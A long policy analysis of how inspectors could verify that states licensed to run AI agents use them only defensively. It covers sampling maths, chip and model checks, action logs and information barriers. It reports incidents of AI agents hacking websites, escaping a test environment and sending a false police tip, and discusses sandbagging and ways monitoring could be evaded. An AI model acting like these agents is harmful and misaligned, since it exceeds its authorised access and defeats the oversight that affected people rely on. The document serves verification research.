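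Outsiders can observe only the effects of an agent's work, sometimes months late. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself and suspected an AI agent, but several days passed before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible. In September the research lab Transluce reported that agents had tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives in May and June. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were, although the behaviour was consistent with activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI. If an enforcer's agent had made those attempts, the Canadians would have known even less about its purpose.

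Intelligence services might do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check compliance with AI rules, including spying, interviews and whistleblower programmes. An enforcer's own staff may well be the most promising source, and one of them might tell an excluded state about misuse.

But spying on closed programmes has a poor record. Before the Gulf War the United States missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear work, and it learned about most of Iraq's germ weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. An excluded state trying to look inside an American or Chinese agent programme would have fewer resources than the United States had, and a harder target. Each enforcer would be the government best able to watch the other, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence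 evidence hard to verify. Brazil, for example, would have to decide whether to believe China's claims about the American programme.

### Promises and late disclosures

An enforcer's promise to use its agents only for defense is not evidence that it will do so. An enforcer that planned to misuse them would make the same promise just as readily as an honest one, because it would otherwise lose its exemption.

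Reports after the fact are a little better, and the 2026 incidents show how they work when nobody is checking. Google confirmed in September, after an enquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its model had hacked three companies in May. Australia's prime minister announced in late September that an OpenAI agent had got into the health statistics portal on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to tell his government. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. (The site marked it as spam.)

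California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found. If California's count is right, officials who questioned OpenAI learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, which is a rough measure, from a single disputed case, of what inspection might add.

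These companies could fairly object that they did come forward. Anthropic went looking for break-ins and published what it found, and OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected. Some of the delay was probably honest, since a company can't report an incident before finding it in its logs. An enforcer would also have a strong reason to behave well, because it might lose the exemption if caught misbehaving.

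Outsiders cannot tell an honest delay from a dishonest one until the report arrives. The companies also had to deal with journalists, victims and a state attorney general. A government running AI agents in secret would face less of that pressure, and it could omit them from its declarations, as the United States did with three secret germ projects. Reputation should restrain an enforcer where misuse is likely to come out, but outsiders can see little of what an enforcer does.

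### From doubt to hedging

The best-documented case of a state refusing inspection out of fear is Iraq in the 1990s. United Nations inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the security service that had concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to these sites.

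Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. High-level American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Koblentz found no evidence for the better-known explanation of the obstruction, which is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and found a good deal of evidence against it.

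An enforcer of an agent ban could make the same mistake faster. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification regime could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation does. This rule is usually sensible, since otherwise any cheat could hide a violation by refusing inspection. But a state that obeys the ban and fears the enforcer would also refuse, and an enforcer with capable agents might act on the presumption before diplomats had met.

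Iraq is weaker evidence that doubt makes states build weapons in secret, since its programmes began long before these inspections. Saddam feared what Washington would do with the information that inspectors collected in Iraq, so opening American laboratories would not have reassured him. A check on how an enforcer uses such information would have addressed that fear more directly.

The main reason to doubt this premise is that nearly all the nuclear treaty's non-weapon states kept their commitments for decades despite unequal inspection. Hedging against enforcers would also be difficult and risky. A state would need chips that others control, and if caught, it could lose the enforcers' protection or invite an attack.

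This objection is probably right about most governments, but it is less convincing about the few that are both technically capable and on bad terms with an enforcer. Enforcers of an agent ban would routinely enter other countries' networks, which weapon states did not do to enforce the nuclear treaty, so those governments would have more reason to be suspicious. A handful of hedgers might be enough to matter, because a ban on agents might not survive even one holdout, though the nuclear treaty has survived several. Whether the ban would survive depends on how much damage a single leaked agent could do, and the evidence on that is still thin.

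### How much a clean report should change a belief

Inspection can lower doubt only if inspectors have a real chance of finding misuse. Suppose an excluded state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an enforcer misuses its agents, and inspectors visit and find nothing. If they would catch misuse 60 percent of the time and never raise false alarms, the state should lower its estimate to about 9 percent.

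Suppose the state has the same information about each of 100 enforcers and estimates that 20 misuse their agents and 80 do not. The inspectors catch 12 of the 20 and miss eight. All 80 honest enforcers get clean reports, so eight of the 88 clean reports are wrong. The chance that an enforcer with a clean report is misusing its agents is therefore about 9 percent.

If inspection caught misuse only 5 percent of the time, inspectors would find one of the 20 cases and miss the rest, so 19 of the 99 clean reports would be wrong. A clean report would still leave about a 19 percent chance of misuse, and the state would learn almost nothing from it.

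The general formula is

chance of misuse after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

where p is the chance of misuse before the inspection and d is the chance that inspection would catch it. A bare promise is the case where d is zero, and it leaves the belief at 20 percent.

The formula assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest enforcer. Coe and Vaynman make the same assumption in their model of arms control, and add that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, though it would make agreements harder to sustain. In this example, if inspectors wrongly accused one honest enforcer in ten, a clean report would still lower the chance to 10 percent. But eight of the 20 accusations would be false, and the accused would be among the most powerful states in the world.

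The state must also know roughly what d is and believe that the inspectors report what they find. A government whose starting estimate was 70 percent would still be at 48 percent after the stronger inspection, so inspection would reassure a moderately worried state more than a hostile one.

Repeated visits help if each gives the inspectors an independent opportunity to find misuse. Two clean reports from the stronger inspection would lower the chance of misuse to about 4 percent. It would take about 18 of the weaker visits to match one strong visit, assuming the enforcer doesn't hide its misuse in the same place every time. If it does, inspectors would learn no more from 18 weaker visits than from one.

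Inspection is likely to be weak if enforcers choose what inspectors see, much as states do in voluntary-offer agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppose an enforcer runs 20 agent programmes, misuses one, and lets inspectors see one. If it picked that programme at random, perfect inspectors would have a 5 percent chance of catching the misuse. An enforcer with something to hide wouldn't pick at random, so the true chance would be lower. To have a 60 percent chance, perfect inspectors would need a complete list of the programmes and the right to pick 12 of them.

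The formula doesn't determine how low the chance must fall before a state should be satisfied. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Excluded states and enforcers could get stuck in the same way. Any government that dislikes an agreement can always correctly object that inspection might miss something.

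### What the ban is meant to deny

The financial cost of inspections is probably the smallest concern, since there would be only a few enforcers to inspect. The larger risk is what inspectors might learn. An agent is a file, so an inspector who copied one would leave with the weapon itself. An inspection meant to reassure Brazil could put a restricted agent in the hands of a criminal gang.

Coe and Vaynman call the general problem the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state is tempted to cheat and another monitors it. The monitor needs enough access to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of inspection. But access can also reveal weaknesses, and beyond some point the monitor would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can work, even when both sides would be better off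 with one.

Invented numbers illustrate the minimum, using a simplified version of their condition that leaves out the discount on future gains. Suppose an enforcer can try each month to use its agents to win lasting dominance. Each attempt lowers its payoff by 0.2 and has a 4 percent chance of success, which would leave it 50 better off than if the agreement collapsed. The agreement itself is worth 10 to it. On average, an attempt gains it 0.04 × 50 − 0.2, or 1.8. The enforcer loses the agreement if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch a failed attempt with probability d, the average loss is 10 × (0.04 + 0.96d). This equals the gain when d is about 15 percent. If the chance of success doubles to 8 percent, d must rise to about 33 percent.

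The maximum would probably be higher for enforcers than for most states. Few excluded states could attack the United States even if they knew exactly how its agents worked. An excluded state that admits inspectors linked to an enforcer takes the greater risk, as Saddam did. The danger to an enforcer is that a secret passes through the inspectors to its main rival or to someone building a rogue agent.

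Governments have also refused inspection because it would expose how weak they were. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspection because its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France had known, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. An enforcer might have a similar reason for secrecy if its agents were less capable than people thought, because the belief that its agents would find any rogue agent might be deterring people from releasing one.

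Supporters of inspection can cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which the Soviet Union refused. American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round of talks they limited access to one production facility and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing details of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the inspections good enough. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength, and an enforcer who says that inspection would endanger its security may have similar motives.

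A sensor worked for missiles because they come out of a factory door and differ in measurable ways. Daley proposes that AI monitoring be "filterable", meaning that the inspected party could separate the fact being checked from everything else and confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Researchers have made a start by measuring and reducing leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley's proposal concerns declarations of large training runs, which use a great deal of electricity and many chips. Filtering the records of agents working inside foreign computers would be harder.

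Daley's most troubling point is that better inspection tools can make agreement harder. An AI system that detects violations in an enforcer's records can infer other things from them, such as when the enforcer is busy or short of chips. The enforcer would expect this and release less data. Excluded states would then be less certain and ask for more access, which would increase the enforcer's fear. The enforcer must also worry about what a future system could extract from records it hands over today.

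Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. This would avoid the trade-off if everybody trusted the third party, but the infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq show how that trust can fail. Leakage is a good reason to limit what inspectors take away and who they work for. It doesn't rule out every inspection, since the superpowers agreed on a safe enough one for missiles after failing the first time.

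### Showing evaders how they are found

An enforcer could open its search records to prove that it had searched only where it was allowed. But those records would also show where it had looked, what it had looked for and what it had missed. That information would be very useful to anyone hiding a rogue agent, and might be useful to the agent itself.

Governments have faced this problem before. Coe and Vaynman cite Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's work on a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that reveals its evidence of another's cheating may become unable to detect later cheating. Daley proposes letting a cleared or jointly trusted panel test sensitive methods of evasion and publish its conclusions and margins of uncertainty while keeping the methods secret. Inspectors of enforcers could work the same way. The IAEA already gives governments its conclusions without most of the evidence.

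The drawback is that excluded states would have to trust the panel, and Daley concedes that no shared assurance is possible if they don't. Inspectors could instead read the search records several months later, once the enforcer had changed its methods. That would protect the methods reasonably well, but an enforcer that was misusing its agents could continue for those months before inspectors saw the records. A mixture seems best, in which inspectors promptly see which systems an agent entered and what it changed there, but wait for the details of how it recognised its target. An evader learns most from the detection method, whereas the owner of a computer mainly wants to know what happened to it.

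### Speed in an emergency

A rogue agent might spread too quickly for a committee to respond. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If a program and all its copies each copied themselves every ten minutes, there would be 4,096 copies after two hours.

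The objection is strong against any rule that makes an enforcer ask permission before each action. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which several parties must approve any enforcement carried out through the verification equipment itself, so that no single party can abuse it. In a fast emergency, this safeguard would cause harmful delay. States could agree in advance on what would trigger enforcement, or let the enforcer stop a program at once and require approval for anything more drastic.

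Inspection need not slow enforcement, because inspectors read the agents' records after the enforcer has acted instead of approving the action beforehand. Officials might still hesitate for fear of criticism, as doctors sometimes do when they expect a lawsuit. A clear rule on defensive use should help, because officials who follow it will have a record to prove that they did.

After-the-fact inspection has the opposite weakness, which is that it can come too late to prevent harm. Daley observes that a regime which detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". Similarly, inspectors who read an enforcer's records a month after an emergency may find that it used the confusion to enter a rival's ministries. The prospect of being found out would deter an enforcer only if discovery had consequences, and punishing an enforcer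 is itself difficult.

### A party entitled to hold the thing

One objection is that a clean inspection might seem to prove little about enforcers, because they would be allowed to have agents, much as the nuclear-weapon states are allowed to have nuclear weapons. A rule on defensive use weakens this objection because it would give inspectors a violation to look for.

The objection still holds on timing. A non-weapon state that diverts plutonium still has to make a bomb, which may leave other governments weeks or months to react. An enforcer already has working agents, so it could pass an inspection in the morning and turn them on a neighbour that afternoon, and even a perfectly accurate report would give no warning. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that the faster a state can gain from cheating, the more closely others must watch it. In the invented example above, if the enforcer's monthly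 chance of success were 16 percent, inspectors would have to catch about 74 percent of failed attempts.

Inspection would do better against slower kinds of misuse. An enforcer might collect software flaws instead of reporting them, map a neighbour's power grid, or read a trade ministry's messages for months before a negotiation. Each of these takes many actions over a long time, and each action leaves a record that inspectors might see. These kinds of misuse are also the easiest for an enforcer to deny. A surprise attack would probably become obvious without inspectors, although who launched it might not.

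Enforcers might not agree to inspection. Daley thinks mutual monitoring is plausible when neither side expects a lead to last. A state that expected to keep its lead permanently would have little reason to accept monitoring, and a two-tier regime would make that expectation more reasonable by forbidding most competitors to catch up. Excluded states would have the most bargaining power before they gave up their own agents. The nuclear treaty followed that pattern, since Britain and the United States offered to accept inspections while they were still seeking signatures, and later requests for wider inspection achieved little.

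## What inspectors could check on an enforcer's AI agents

An enforcer that accepted inspection could declare five things about its AI agents for inspectors to check: the chips they run on, the trained model they use, the time and electricity their jobs take, the traces their actions leave on other people's computers, and how they behave in staged situations. Inspectors would need measures like these because they can't weigh software as IAEA inspectors weigh plutonium.

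Almost every check would risk exposing secrets that a thief could use. The enforcer would therefore insist on managed access, which lets inspectors check an agreed fact without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows this when inspectors investigate a suspected violation. The host government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and it may have the inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. Most proposals for checking AI try to provide managed access through software.

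### The chips

The enforcer would declare the number, types, serial numbers and locations of the AI chips its agents run on. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips, check a sample of serial numbers against the list, and install seals and cameras. Governments could start doing this almost at once, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of its 2024 paper on verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also puts physical inspection in its most mature category, though visits take a lot of labour and leave gaps between them.

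Between visits, a chip could help prove its location. Servers at known places send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and manufacturers did not design current chips to protect it from a well-funded government.

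A rival would learn from the list of chips how much computing power the enforcer has and where to aim a missile. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A correct count covers only the chips on the list. The United States has so much of the world's AI computing that a few hundred unlisted chips used by its enforcement agency would be hard to notice.

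### The identity of the model

The enforcer would need to identify the model its agents use without handing it over. It can do this with a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing companies that sell access to language models, has the company publish a hash of its model when the service starts, which commits the company to that model. An enforcer's declaration should also cover the software around the model, including its standing instructions and the tools it can use, because the same model can work as a translator or as an agent.

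Publishing a hash is easy. It is much harder to show that the chips are really running the model behind it.

One way to check an enforcer's model, described in *DiFR* (2025), is to send it questions with the random element of its answers switched off, put the same questions to a trusted copy, and compare the outputs. Anyone can already do this with a model whose trained parameters are public, and the paper includes a small trial on companies that run Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for customers. But an enforcer's model would be secret, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that checks of this type need someone who has the parameters, the full input and the seed, which is the starting number for the model's random choices.

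Inspectors could instead rely on confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that lets a protected area of the chip sign a statement about the program it is running. *FlashProve-Next* objects that this moves the trust to the company that made the chip. If the United States were the enforcer and used Nvidia chips, Brazil would be relying on an American company's word about the American government's agents. The technology also has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing features.

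A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip's maker. It shows mathematically that somebody did a calculation as stated, and it reveals nothing else. But the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes about 71 to 93 times as long to prove its result as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. It also proves a simplified, whole-number version of the model. The real model diverges from that version over long sequences, so an honest company may be unable to produce a proof. Agents work in long sequences, so zero-knowledge proofs suit them poorly for now.

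A hash reveals almost nothing about the model, although a new hash would tell rivals that the enforcer had upgraded its agents.

### The jobs on the chips

The enforcer would declare every job its chips run, such as training a model or running an agent, and inspectors would look for signs of undeclared jobs. For agents, the most useful unit is the session, one run of an agent from its first instruction to its last action.

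Inspectors could detect some signs of training from outside the chips, because training a large model draws heavy power for long periods and moves a lot of data between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using such measurements identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in data centres whose operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide training, or published how often power readings alone raise a false alarm. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which concerns the electrical current that feeds the chips, cites recordings in which training was deliberately hidden inside jobs declared as ordinary service.

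Power readings could help inspectors detect enforcers that use their agents to build stronger agents. If other states allowed training only up to a declared ceiling, inspectors could look for training above it. The readings can't distinguish defence from attack, because a session that deletes a rogue agent may use as much electricity as one that reads a minister's email.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest. The slow connections have enough capacity to send text but not to train a large model across groups. An enforcer could then run its agents in the data centre but would have trouble training their successors there. According to the paper, this should need only minor changes to existing technology.

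Inspectors could also check whether an enforcer's declared uses account for all the hours its chips could run. Suppose a hypothetical enforcer declares 2,000 chips, which provide 1,440,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its declared sessions account for 1,300,000 hours, and maintenance and idle time for 100,000. The remaining 40,000, like material unaccounted for at a plutonium factory, may be only measurement error, but they equal about 56 chips working all month. Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting, and they think it suits rules under which a small undeclared share is not a major concern. A small share might be a major concern with an enforcer, since a few agents could do a lot of damage.

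The readings would also show how busy the enforcer was each day, and might give away that an operation was under way.

### The record of the agents' actions

The record of actions is the most direct evidence of whether the enforcer has followed the rule for defensive use. For each session, the enforcer would declare who authorised the target, what triggered the action, which systems the agent entered and what it changed there. Inspectors would have to establish that the record is genuine and complete.

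*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that could help inspectors check an enforcer's agents. It would sit on a data centre's connection to the outside world and hash and time-stamp everything passing in or out. The enforcer would later have to show that its declared jobs match the stored hashes, and hashes without a matching job would point to work it had left out. Inspectors would need to read only the traffic that the enforcer opened for checking. The design is only schematic and is meant for finding undeclared computing, but it suits this purpose rather well, because an agent in a data centre can reach other people's computers only through the centre's outside connection.

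Excluded states would also have records. If an enforcer records that an agent entered three servers in São Paulo on 4 May, the owners' logs should show the visit, much as a fuel factory's receipts should match a reprocessing plant's shipments. A visit that appeared in the Brazilian logs but not in the enforcer's record would be strong evidence of an omission. This comparison needs no new technology, but it works only if the owner notices the visit and can tell whose agent it was. The Canadian archive case, in which investigators could not confidently name the agents' operator, suggests this will often be difficult.

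The record would reveal more than anything else inspectors could ask for, possibly including unrepaired software flaws. Because it could leak, inspectors should probably see it only on equipment that limits what they can take away.

### Behaviour under test

An enforcer might declare that its agents stay within the authorised target even when a shortcut lies outside it. Testers could set up a mock rogue agent on a practice network, put some systems that offer shortcuts out of bounds, and count how often the enforcer's agent enters them. Companies and government institutes already test models in roughly this way. But MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

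Testers would also need to know that they had the model the enforcer uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using hardware that protects both sides' secrets to check that the code and parameters in the test match those in use. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues, who describe the pilot, expect that attackers could break into current versions of the hardware.

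Announced tests are weaker than secret ones because a model can sandbag, or perform below its real ability, when it knows it is being tested. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges. *IMMACULATE* partly addresses this by having the auditor send questions that look like any customer's. An enforcer's agents have no customers, so inspectors would have to mix staged emergencies into the agents' ordinary work. The enforcer might reasonably refuse, because a false alarm could distract its staff from a real one.

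Good test results would reassure excluded states about accidents but reveal little about the enforcer's orders, because an agent that never strays from its instructions will also carry out a bad one. Developers might train agents to refuse orders that violate an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as probably feasible for 2024 systems, given substantial effort and a few years of research, but MIRI's later summary describes such training as far from reliable. The test results would also show how capable the agents are, which would be useful to anyone planning to release a rogue agent.

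### One inspection from start to finish

Inspectors can combine several of these checks by rerunning a random part of the declared work, which Baker and colleagues call partial re-execution. Suppose the enforcer with 2,000 chips ran 400,000 agent sessions last month.

1. The enforcer records every session as it happens, including the model's hash, the instructions, everything the agent received, everything it produced, and the seeds. It adds a random number to each record, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents, and computes a hash. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one string remains, and gives that string to the inspectors. The string is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It fixes the contents of all 400,000 records without showing any of them.
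2. The inspectors draw a random sample of sessions. They do this only after they have the commitment, so the enforcer can't choose what to write once it knows which records they will read. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking networks of computers that run language models, uses the same order, and draws its random numbers in a way that the participants can't predict.
3. The enforcer opens the sampled records inside a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have reason to trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the enforcer controls every connection to the outside and limits how much information can leave.
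4. The cluster hashes each sampled record again and combines the result with its neighbours' hashes until it reaches the top. With 400,000 records this takes 19 rounds. If anyone has altered the record, the final string will differ from the commitment.
5. The cluster loads the declared model, checks its hash and gives it the recorded inputs. The agent does not go back onto the internet, because the servers it visited will have changed since.
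6. The cluster compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. Small differences can be innocent, since chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles, with a remedy for each, and conclude that exact repetition is feasible. *DiFR* offers a way to check outputs despite such differences.
7. Somebody, or some program, compares each sampled session with the rule for defensive use. Only the verdicts leave the cluster.

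A match in step six shows that the declared model produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs, but not that the inputs were real. An enforcer could in principle commit to a consistent record of a session that never took place, so inspectors would also want an independent log of the traffic, such as the one the gateway device would keep.

The last step is the least settled. Baker and colleagues consider fixed software, human auditors and AI auditors. Fixed software leaks the least, but its designers have to foresee every kind of violation. Human auditors can investigate anything odd, but they remember what they read. An AI auditor could investigate too and then have its memory wiped, but it is not yet known when such systems will be reliable enough. An excluded state might also wonder who trained the auditor.

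The checks appear to need little storage or computing. *IMMACULATE* estimates that the data needed for checking takes up about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word). If each session ran to 50,000 tokens, the month's logs would need 20 terabytes, which fits on a few disks. Rerunning 3,000 of the 400,000 sessions would repeat less than one percent of the work, or about what 15 of the enforcer's chips do in a month.

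### How many sessions to draw

If a share f of the sessions are misuse and inspectors draw n of them at random, then

chance of drawing at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance that a single randomly drawn session is innocent is 1 − f, where f is the fraction of sessions that are misuse, so the chance that all n draws are innocent is (1 − f)^n. If one session in 1,000 is misuse, the chance that 3,000 draws are all innocent is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent, so inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one case of misuse. For small f, inspectors need roughly 3/f draws to have a 95 percent chance, or about 30,000 if one session in 10,000 is misuse.

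Inspectors would need to check far more of an enforcer's outputs than a commercial audit requires. *DiFR* can detect a badly configured system from a handful of samples because the system produces faulty outputs consistently. An enforcer's misuse would be occasional and mixed in with honest work, so a small sample could miss it.

Misuse in one of every 1,000 sessions would mean 400 misused sessions in a month of 400,000, which is more like a campaign than a lapse. If the enforcer misused its agents in only one session, inspectors would have to draw 380,000 of the 400,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including it. Random sampling is therefore good at catching repeated misuse but poor at catching a single incident. Inspectors could do somewhat better by drawing more heavily from the sessions that worry people most, such as those that entered government networks.

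The formula gives the chance that a sample includes a misuse, but inspectors also have to recognise it. A session that maps a power grid may look like a search for rogue agents. If inspectors recognise only half of the misuses they draw, f is effectively halved, and 3,000 sessions give a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. They would need about 6,000 sessions to get back to 95 percent.

The formula also assumes that the misuse is among the declared sessions. If it ran on computing that the enforcer never declared, f is zero, and no sample is large enough to find it. If there is an 80 percent chance that any misuse is among the declared sessions, and inspectors recognise half of the misuse they draw, their 3,000 sessions have about a 62 percent chance of exposing it. That chance is close to the one for the stronger inspection in the earlier example, which cut an excluded state's suspicion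 from 20 percent to about 9. Most of the shortfall from 95 percent comes from imperfect recognition and undeclared computing, and a bigger sample would only partly fix it.

### Computing that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses are accurate and permitted, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A cheat will pick whichever part is easiest to get round, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. A full version of any one of the paper's six layers should cover both tasks:

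- security features built into the chips, which could log what the chips do
- taps on the network that carries data between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use, together with reruns of sampled jobs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation. To protect informers, a treaty could require all relevant staff to make regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody stands out. Inspectors could ask each person to check the parts of the declaration they know about. The method relies on having many potential informers. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, but an enforcement unit might be much smaller and consist largely of vetted intelligence officers, who would probably be more loyal.

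Scale is a similar problem. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips working for months, and a harmful use of agents could need far fewer. They think chip features and network taps might work for smaller uses, but power sensors and staff reports probably would not. Enforcers are therefore most likely to escape inspection when they run agents on few chips.

Keeping the agents in one place would help inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes strong security to stop a model's parameters from leaving a data centre, followed by close monitoring of that centre. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting the parameters so that only approved chips can read them. If a treaty allowed restricted agents only in one named building, a copy anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it had been used for. Inspectors would still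 have to find the copy, but a whistleblower could report it without knowing its purpose.

### When the methods would be ready

Researchers agree that the technical methods are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between rival governments, but they disagree about how soon the methods will be and what states could do in the meantime.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the vast majority of its methods need years of research, but that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about checking data centres after five years of serious effort, but judge that states could not do it today. They base this judgement on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training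 over many small data centres. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that the parties verify together.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic, finding that the methods treaties most need are the least mature. It cites estimates that building computing meters into chips would take 18 months to four years and that spreading those chips widely enough would take another four, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Baker and colleagues give no timeline. They describe a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, but expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the open problems they list were receiving little or no work.

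*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, considers what the United States and China, the two likeliest enforcers, might accept from each other. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by their names, these seem to rely respectively on human inspectors, evidence that others can check, and specially built equipment. The abstract sets no timetable. It describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

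Part of the disagreement is about equipment. The longest estimate assumes new chips, while Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues rely more on devices that technicians could add to existing data centres. Enforcers would be an easier case than the world's AI industry, the focus of most of this work. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing one enforcer's 2,000 chips would cost $60 million. A few purpose-built sites could probably have good inspection equipment years before a global system did. Undeclared computing would be harder to rule out than usual, because an enforcer is also a government with a large AI industry and secret services.

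### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

Governments have tried once before to let international inspectors check objects that the inspectors were not allowed to see. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had surplus weapon plutonium after the Cold War, and the IAEA was meant to confirm that it stayed out of weapons for good. Much of it was still in warhead parts, whose shape and composition were secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids weapon states to help others make nuclear weapons, so the two countries could not show such parts to inspectors from non-weapon states.

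Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector beside a closed container can reveal a good deal about what is inside. Because a full reading would have revealed too much to the inspectors, the three parties settled on checking only whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (with no more than a small proportion of the isotope plutonium-240), and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum weight. Detectors and a computer would take the readings inside a closed system and show only a green or red light for each check. Engineers call the equipment and procedures that hold back everything else an information barrier. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component.

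The host needed to be sure that the equipment leaked no secrets, and the inspectors needed to be sure that its green light reflected a real measurement. The usual remedies were to use simple designs that both sides had examined, test the equipment on plutonium of known composition, and choose units at random for close examination. Baker and colleagues propose very similar measures for trusted clusters and monitoring devices.

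An information barrier would suit some questions about AI agents, such as whether the model's hash matches the declaration, whether the rerun gave the recorded outputs, and whether any sampled session entered a system that was not on the list of authorised targets. For the last question, a computer only has to compare the systems entered with the authorised targets, and the inspectors would not have to see either list. Whether an agent did more than it needed to is harder to reduce to a yes or no because, unlike weapon-grade plutonium, excessive force inside someone else's network has no agreed definition.

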